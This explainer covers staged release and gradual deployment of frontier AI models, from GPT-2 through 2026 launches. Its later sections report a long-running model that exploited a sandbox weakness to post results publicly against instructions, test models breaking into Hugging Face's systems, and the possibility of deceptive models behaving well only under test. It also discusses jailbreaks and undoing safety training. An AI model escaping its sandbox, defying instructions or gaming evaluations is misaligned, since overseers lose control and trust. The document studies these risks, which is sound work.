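# Staged Release of Frontier AI Models: Gradual Deployment, Safeguards and Speculation About Unreleased Models

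## What is a staged release of an AI model?

In a staged release, an AI developer widens access to a new model in steps, finding and fixing problems at each step before taking the next. The practice matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Developers, known in the field as "labs", often have a working model well before the public can use it. Staged release is part of a wider policy called gradual deployment, which means putting AI capability into use in small steps instead of large jumps.

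The first stage is training, in which the lab's computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and, in later rounds, follows instructions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the lab. Internal deployment begins when the lab's own staff and systems start using the model, for example to write code or run experiments. Under restricted access, outside organisations and people can also use the model if the lab or a government has vetted them. General availability begins when any ordinary customer can use it.

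These phases can overlap, and some models are never released. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a survey of how developers released models between 2018 and 2022, Solaiman (2023) noted that a developer can keep a fully trained model secret even from most of its own organisation. Outsiders then cannot measure the internal–public gap, the difference in capability between the models a lab uses itself and those the public can use.

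### Why a lab can withdraw a service but not a file

A lab can give outsiders access to a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software query the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

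As Toh and Jain explain in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a lab that hosts its model can watch how people use it and, if something goes wrong, slow down or cut off a customer, update the protections, or retire the model. The lab can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer, and whoever holds that copy can also retrain it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

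A model is both a piece of information and a tool, and *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) builds on this distinction. A lab that runs the model on a server can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access. The lab controls who uses the model and for what, and it also stops users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape those controls.

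Releasing only part of the information works badly, because no part of it is useful only for good purposes. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate anything with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

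Hosting a model does not give the lab complete control over it. Withdrawing the model stops future use, but people keep any text or code they have already obtained from it. The weights can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion from a server, planning to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman somebody leaked them 12 days in. Users can also attack a hosted model through the functions the lab leaves open. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through the lab's own fine-tuning service, which trains the model further on a customer's examples. The lab can at least notice such an attack and close the account.

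### What a lab can stage

The oldest way to stage a release is by size, with the lab releasing a small version of a model before the large one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. A lab can also give some people access before others. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they would have a head start in looking for zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) before attackers got the same capability.

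A lab can also release a model to everyone with some functions switched off. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared the labs' fine-tuning services and listed Anthropic as offering fine-tuning on Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model. A lab can similarly hold back tools such as web search, or agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own.

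The strictness of the safeguards can also change from stage to stage. Safeguards limit harmful use. They include monitoring, identity checks, training the model to refuse, and safety classifiers, which are separate detectors that read requests, answers or the model's internal activity and flag or block the dangerous ones. A lab may refuse a flagged request or use a fallback, sending the request to a weaker model. Labs worry about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting the model to give help that the safeguards should block, and especially about universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. A lab that doubts its safeguards can start strict and loosen them later. According to Shevlane, around 2021 OpenAI did not want outside developers to build open-ended chatbots on its model GPT-3, though it would probably have allowed a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions. In late 2022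 OpenAI launched its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

Finally, a lab can limit how much each account can use the model, for instance by allowing each new customer a hundred requests a day. Shevlane adds that a quota makes it harder for a rival to copy the model, because training a new model on the old one's answers takes a great many of them.

### GPT-2, the first test case

The term came into use in AI with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, using 8 million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening with a page of fairly coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use the full model to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It therefore published a much smaller version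 and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped that few would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss the implications. The company did not adopt the phrase "staged release" until May, when it released the next size of the model. It defined the phrase as the gradual release of a family of models over time. Between stages, people were to study the models, debate their effects on society and see what each release had done.

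| 2019 | Parameters (the count of weights) | Share of the full model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a baseline for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A trained detector, updated report |

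(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Much of the research on GPT-2 came from outside partners, who had the full model long before the public did. Two researchers at Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, tested whether readers believed its news articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The 72% figure slightly overstates the model's ability because a person had selected the samples, as a propagandist would. A later Cornell survey rated credibility on a ten-point scale, and the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI counted the small gain between the last two as a reason for releasing the full model.

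Detection went less well. OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a usable system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Accuracy needs to be that high because, on a site with a million human posts a day, a detector that wrongly flags one human text in twenty would flag 50,000 of them, and one that wrongly flags one in a thousand would still flag 1,000.

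Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that it could produce propaganda for each ideology. Outside such research, OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

That last finding is hard to interpret. The delay may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may never have been good enough for anyone to want to misuse it. Misuse may also have gone undetected, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat.

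The delay did not stop others from building similar models. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. That same month two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, more than two months before OpenAI published the original. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before and that Google supplied the computing, worth about $50,000. Their model scored close to the original on most tests. The students argued that OpenAI could not keep such a model out of others' hands if two beginners could reproduce it, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. In 2023 people were still downloading their reconstruction of the training data close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown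 University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Copying GPT-2 was not trivial, though. Connor Leahy, another student, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used. Leahy at first believed it matched GPT-2, but it was far worse. In *Addendum*, Leahy reported its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, as 43.79 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2. On another test, the scores were 109.47 and 8.63. Leahy thought the faults would be easy to fix but still decided not to release the model.

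OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 held back only some people, and it worked partly by persuading other developers to withhold their own models. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI kept back the large versions of their text generator, GROVER, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its model. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, so the last stage of the delay protected very little. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

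Reactions were mixed from the start. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, set out a case for releasing the model but did not claim to know whether OpenAI had made the right choice. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim of staged release as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. It also warns that in such partnerships, testers who depend on a lab for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results, and it proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose the testers.

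### From smaller weights to wider access

In 2020, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, through an API instead of repeating the staged release it had used for GPT-2. It approved users one by one and kept the weights. Shevlane treats GPT-3 as an early case of structured access, but classes GPT-2's release as only "selective disclosure". Limiting model size was a crude control because the smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, including harmless uses. OpenAI also couldn't control what people did with the files once they had them.

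Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, arranged the options on a gradient with six levels:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or app for entering requests | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A channel for software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
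| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

The more open a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study it and the less control its developer has over it. Staged release is an odd entry in this list because it describes movement between the other levels. GPT-2 moved towards the downloadable end, while frontier models today more often move only within the hosted and API levels. In Solaiman's data, limited access became more common after GPT-2, and the more powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed.

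The term "staged release" has become less precise since 2019, when a stage was a set of weights of a known size. For a model that stays on a server, the term has no exact definition, but it roughly means that the lab starts with limited access and uses it to find and fix problems. The stages can be groups of customers, functions, safeguards or weeks of testing. In late June 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that the US government had asked it to stagger the release of its newest model to leave time for safety evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

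The term "staged release" is so loose that a lab can apply it to almost any slow launch. A company short of computing capacity also admits customers in batches, which looks the same from outside. A fair test is whether what the lab learns at one stage could change the next. The release of GPT-2 meets this test, at least as OpenAI described it. In August 2019 the company said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might alter its plan to publish the full model.

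Keeping models on servers also lets the lab decide who gets what access, and Shevlane considers the objection that this concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing weights leaves each person free to use a model but gives nobody a say in how others use it. The point about open weights is fair, but the objection still holds wherever no outside body has set rules.

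### Capability thresholds

OpenAI decided whether to continue the staged release of GPT-2 by weighing several considerations, including how easily each size produced coherent text and how soon others would catch up, rather than by following a fixed rule. Labs have since tried to make part of that judgement in advance by defining capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab must add safeguards.

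The thresholds appear in documents that labs call frontier safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of them. A lab usually starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible way the AI could lead to severe harm. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The lab works out what abilities a model would need to cause that harm, and sets these as the threshold. It then tests each new model, trying to draw out its full abilities to avoid underestimating it. If the model has reached the threshold, the lab must protect the weights better against theft and strengthen the safeguards on use. Nine of the twelve policies contained thresholds of this kind, and nine set conditions for halting deployment if the protections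 fall short.

OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, has two levels. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

Words such as "meaningful" are vague, and a lab under commercial pressure has a motive to interpret them in its own favor. Even so, a published threshold gives outsiders a standard to hold the lab to. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

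Thresholds set the protections a model must have, and staging controls how fast access widens once those protections are in place. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at the High level needs strong safeguards before deployment but only adequate security during development. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI ever plans to release it.

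## What is gradual deployment meant to achieve?

Labs and researchers have given five main reasons for deploying AI gradually. Limited use can reveal problems that tests miss. Defenders can get a head start on attackers. A lab can try its safeguards on a weaker model before relying on them for a stronger one. Institutions adapt better to small steps than to large ones. A lab can also reverse a limited release more easily than a full one. These reasons sometimes conflict. For example, a lab that keeps a strong model private to help defenders also makes the next step larger for the public.

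### Finding problems that tests miss

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-2's model sizes to leave time to analyse risks and to let findings from the smaller models guide decisions about the larger ones. OpenAI (2020) again started small when it launched its API, because it knew it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology.

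OpenAI learned from two years of API use that it had partly prepared for the wrong kinds of misuse. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3. It had expected mainly political disinformation, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped output length because it feared long fake articles. A small trial of longer output showed that the caps had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts boosting misleading content could be the greater risk. The company ended its waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

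O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) explain in *Deployment corrections* why testing before release can't catch everything. A general-purpose model has too many uses for testers to try them all. Some failures appear only when the model interacts with real attackers or other companies' systems, and some harms build up slowly. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Even a thorough test can go out of date, because users find ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools.

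A 2026 case involved only a lab's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but this one often kept looking for a way out. In one internal test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

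OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behavior. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gave no counts, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. Still, the company found the problem while few people were using the model, and it changed the safeguards before restoring access.

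A lab learns from a narrow release only if it monitors use closely, and it learns mainly about the kind of users it admits. Vetted engineers at a bank are unlikely to advertise fake medicines, so the lab would learn little about that kind of misuse from a trial with them. The lab must also be able to recover from the first failures.

### Giving defenders a head start

A security researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells its maker first and publishes the details after the maker has had time to fix it. This practice is known as responsible or coordinated disclosure. OpenAI borrowed the term in February 2019, when it called its handling of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the analogy misplaced because responsible disclosure always aims at publication within a reasonable time. The analogy was also weak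 because GPT-2 had exposed no flaw that a software maker could patch.

Delaying a release can help even where no patch exists. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) argued that a delay could slow the spread of a technology enough for society to strengthen its defences. Their examples include platforms learning to identify cloned voices and telephone companies making caller numbers harder to fake. They also described a "defector problem", in which some developers hold back but others may not, and may gain a competitive edge.

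*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) developed the idea for cybersecurity as "differential access", which means shaping who gets an AI capability so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It criticises labs for asking how attackers could misuse a capability without also asking whether important defenders could safely use it. It recommends promoting wide use of low-risk capabilities and refusing access to the most dangerous ones by default, with exceptions for a few carefully chosen defenders. It suggests favouring organisations whose work protects others, such as software suppliers, which can protect all of their customers by fixing their own products.

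The release of Claude Mythos Preview fits the disclosure analogy much better than GPT-2's did, because people can fix vulnerabilities in software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the restricted release, reported that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic expected other developers to soon have similar capabilities, including some who might not deploy them safely, and wanted defenders to use the model before then.

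Giving defenders early access works only if they fix flaws faster than attackers obtain an equivalent model. *Asymmetry by Design* gives reasons to doubt that they will. Many defenders lack the money and expertise to use such tools even when they have access. Attackers may use open-weight models just behind the frontier, steal a better model or, if they work for a capable government, build their own.

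### Trying safeguards on a weaker model

Releasing a weaker model first lets a lab test its safeguards with ordinary customers, who provide evidence that hired testers can't. Customers send many harmless requests that look dangerous, which shows the lab how often its classifiers block legitimate work. Some customers also attempt real misuse, and an attacker who gets past the safeguards gains less from a weaker model.

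OpenAI used small versions of GPT-2 to inform its decisions about larger ones, and Anthropic applied a similar idea to safeguards in 2026. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it said it would first launch new cyber safeguards with a model from its less powerful Opus line. It released that model about a week later. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the company experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training and added safeguards that detect and block high-risk cybersecurity requests. It said that what it learned would help it work towards a broad release of models as capable as Mythos Preview.

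That release came in June with Claude Fable 5. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in the safeguards. The sequence matches the plan, though it does not show how much the trial on Opus 4.7 contributed.

A trial of safeguards on a weaker model is probably a better guide to false alarms on a stronger model than to attacks on it. Programmers will ask both models for much the same help, but a skilled attacker has little reason to spend weeks breaking into a model with reduced cyber abilities, and may keep a good jailbreak secret until a better target appears. If a trial on a weak model draws few attacks, the safeguards can therefore look stronger than they are.

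### Giving institutions time to adapt

Society also has to adjust to what AI can do, and this takes longer than patching software. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues hoped that releasing GPT-2 in stages would give people time to become slightly more sceptical readers.

OpenAI later made adaptation central to its case for releasing models at all. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, it argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It said this would give people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. It wanted to avoid society having only "one shot to get it right". Two months later, it added in *Our approach to AI safety* that people join the debate about AI more effectively once they have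 used it themselves.

OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. It means releasing a series of systems, each somewhat better than the last, and using what people do with one to prepare the next. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in April 2023, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman suggested making the steps even smaller by releasing successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points during a single training run.

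OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were true, labs would learn little from current systems about the decisive one, and the best practice would be to treat each current system with more caution than it seemed to need. OpenAI cites its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as an example. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, a lab makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

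Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the GPT-2 report, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the post subtly tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The 2019 report supports his first complaint, since GPT-2's staged release closely resembles what OpenAI now calls iterative deployment.

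Brundage's other worry points to an ambiguity in gradual deployment. A lab can make steps smaller by slowly widening access to each model, which makes the public wait, or by releasing models earlier and more often, which gives the public new capabilities sooner. OpenAI's argument about adaptation mostly supports early release, while the argument about defenders' needs mostly supports delay.

OpenAI's argument also assumes that lessons from one model apply to the next, though it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". The company allows for exceptions to gradual deployment. In 2023 it said that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. In 2025 it said that it might limit a risky system to trusted users, or release tools the system had developed instead of the system itself.

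The delay from gradual deployment is useful mainly if governments and companies use it to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that some adaptation will happen by default but that adapting enough will require foresight and considerable investment. Society could make dangerous uses of a capability harder, block the first harms or limit the damage that follows. Restricting the capability itself becomes less feasible over time because smaller and smaller groups become able to train advanced systems.

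Small steps also have a drawback, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "slow drip problem". When research advances slowly and continuously, it is hard to say when it becomes dangerous. Ten modest releases may add up to a change that people would have resisted if it had come all at once. Capability thresholds partly address this, because a lab sets them before it knows which release will cross them.

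### Reversing a limited release

Ovadya and Whittlestone compared access to a technology to a ratchet, because society can increase access but generally cannot undo the increase. OpenAI had the same concern in 2020. It found it hard to predict how people would use its models, so it thought it safer to start with an API and broaden access over time than to publish weights it could never recall.

A lab that keeps a model's weights private can restrict the model after release without shutting it down. O'Brien and colleagues list several such measures, from blocking particular users to banning certain uses. They imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on requests. Users then build autonomous agents, which a political group uses against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for most customers but exempts some it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.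 It raises the limit again months later, after identifying the culprits and adding protections.

A model becomes harder to withdraw as more people use it. Hospitals or software companies may have built services on it, and a sudden shutdown could harm the people who use those services. The lab also risks losing income, damaging its reputation and losing customers to rivals. Starting with a few users limits the harm from withdrawing the model, as long as the lab warns them that it may restrict access and they have an alternative.

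Some effects remain even when a lab reacts quickly. OpenAI soon closed the GitHub post that its long-running model had made without permission, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited the method in the post. This did no serious harm, since the method was only a better way to train a small model. If the post had contained instructions for an attack, people who had read it could have used them even after OpenAI closed it.

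### Is staging necessary if other safeguards work?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI labs, doubted that staged release adds much protection against outsiders misusing models that stay on a lab's servers, if the lab takes its other precautions well. In the forum post *Staged release*, online by June 2024, Stein-Perlman observed that new models rarely went far beyond existing ones, so labs had little need to introduce them gradually.

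A lab could also prevent misuse by running tests that draw out a model's dangerous abilities, leaving a safety margin in case the tests underestimate them, building safeguards that withstand attack, and monitoring requests and fine-tuning data. If a lab did all this well, staging would seem "superfluous". Stein-Perlman did not think any lab did all of it very well yet, and expected staging to matter more once fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse.

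The post tentatively recommended that labs at first release frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, which is software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks. Or they could give fuller access only to trusted users, or to few enough people to monitor closely. Stein-Perlman knew of only one earlier analysis of the subject, Shevlane's dissertation *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which drew on 42 interviews with AI researchers.

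One commenter on *Staged release* agreed that a lab need not stage the release of a model that does little more than earlier ones, provided the model also has no unfixed weaknesses that somewhat broader testing would find. A lab can't easily confirm this without the broader testing, and a narrow release is one way to do it. The same commenter stressed that staging stops a lab from publishing a powerful model's weights immediately. When one commenter noted that users normally build their own scaffolding, another replied that a lab could prevent some kinds with usage limits, monitoring and terms of service.

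Developments in 2026 weakened both parts of the objection for the most capable models. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "leap" in cyber skills, so the jump was no longer small. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at the model's level of capability, but said the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. The objection also overlooks failures that don't involve misuse. OpenAI's long-running model broke rules while trying to complete its tasks, without anyone misusing it, and a lab needs to find that kind of failure even if it has excellent protection against malicious customers.

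The objection still holds for ordinary upgrades. Anthropic made Opus 4.7 generally available at launch, which was reasonable given its more modest abilities. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, similarly treats staged deployment as one of several layers of protection and says that models with better-trained behavior might need fewer access restrictions. How much staging a model needs thus depends on the size of the advance and the quality of the other layers.

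### A worked example: when to widen access

Suppose a lab has a finished but unannounced model called Heron. Heron and all the numbers here are invented. Heron can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The lab gives it to selected defenders, who fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. When the lab releases Heron to everyone, attackers exploit the unfixed flaws, and each one causes 1 unit of harm. Each month of delay also causes 50 units of harm, because ordinary users go without a useful model.

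After t months, 1,000 × 0.8^t flaws remain. Defenders will fix a fifth of them in the next month, so waiting that month prevents 200 × 0.8^t units of harm. The lab should keep waiting while that figure is above 50.

| Months waited | Harm from unfixed flaws | Cost of delay | Total cost | Harm prevented by one more month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 | 800 | 50 | 850 | 160 |
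| 2 | 640 | 100 | 740 | 128 |
| 3 | 512 | 150 | 662 | 102 |
| 4 | 410 | 200 | 610 | 82 |
| 5 | 328 | 250 | 578 | 66 |
| 6 | 262 | 300 | 562 | 52 |
| 7 | 210 | 350 | 560 | 42 |
| 8 | 168 | 400 | 568 | 34 |

Delay is worthwhile for up to seven months. The seventh month prevents 52 units of harm for a loss of 50, while an eighth would prevent only 42. The first three months provide about three-quarters of the total saving. The exact date matters much less, since releasing after five months is only 18 units worse than releasing after seven.

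Good safeguards can make immediate release the best choice. If they stop 90% of misuse, each unfixed flaw causes only 0.1 units of harm. The first month of waiting then prevents 20 units of harm but causes a loss of 50, so the lab should release Heron immediately with its safeguards, for a total loss of 100. The same is true whenever the safeguards stop more than 75% of misuse. If they stop only 60%, the lab should wait three months. A lab that has tried its safeguards on a weaker model has a better idea of how much misuse they stop.

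How long a delay is worthwhile also depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. If they fix only 5% of the remaining flaws each month, the first month of delay prevents 50 units of harm, which only offsets the 50 units lost by waiting, and every later month does more harm than good. If they fix half of the remaining flaws each month, four months of delay are enough.

Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards at month six. Attackers can then target the remaining 262 flaws whatever the lab does, so further delay protects nobody, and the lab should release Heron at six months instead of seven. A lab rarely knows when a rival will release, though. If there is a one-in-four chance each month that a rival will release such a model before defenders finish that month's fixes, the expected benefit of waiting falls by a quarter and the best delay drops to five months.

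The example leaves out a great deal. Someone might steal Heron during the delay and could attack while the lab still believed it was protecting people. Real flaws differ in severity, programmers create new ones, and users can take months to install a fix. Defenders would probably fix the easy flaws first and then slow down. They would also keep working after the release, perhaps faster, because many more of them would have the model. Safeguards that stop attackers can also hinder these defenders.

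A lab would also be unsure of every number. If it knew only that defenders fix between 5% and 20% of the remaining flaws each month, the best delay could be anything from zero to seven months.

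## How does an unreleased model get from training to the public?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in 2026, four weeks after a first warning about its abilities, and published several accounts of the process. The model succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release had begun with a government-approved preview. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra's training run was OpenAI's largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at a site in Texas.

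### The Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model then still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The word "Critical" comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. Severe harm here means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy's High and Critical thresholds cover three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

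In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, called exploits, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Hardened systems have extra layers of protection, so a single flaw is rarely enough to take one over. The second condition is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

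A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI first deployed a model that it treated as High in February 2026, six months before its warning about Astra.

### The evidence

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later, it published more detail in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that a lab publishes with the model.

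One piece of evidence was ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in V8, a program that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning Astra might have learned about these flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different published one.

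OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra's training data could not have covered them, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer documentation gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time at best. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, reached 5.5%. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days.

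The drop from 100% to 31.5% does not show how much contamination raised the first score, because the two tests are scored differently. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds and partial credit for progress, while the 31.5% counts only complete successes.

Experts at OpenAI also asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked it to attack the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra took full control within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the products' names because some systems might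 still be unpatched.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran its own evaluations. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on two of Irregular's tests and three that OpenAI ran.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in programs that run web pages' code | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how software functions without its source code (best of four tries) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
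| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attack exercises | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra was clearly more capable, but the evidence that it met the threshold as worded is weaker. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's expert assessments describe success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in its hardest category. OpenAI's policy allows for judgement, since it bases the decision on all the available evidence and treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Based on the published results, OpenAI seems to have chosen the more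 cautious reading.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI had slowed its work before it warned about Astra. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was training it in the same period and had to decide whether its research systems could contain Astra.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the incident, the company paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, and let them resume one by one as it secured them. The company also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. This stage carries particular risks because the model often runs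 code and uses tools while it learns.

The 7 August finding led to a further pause, covering all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Much of that work was still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI prioritized moving safety research into the new, more secure environments. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

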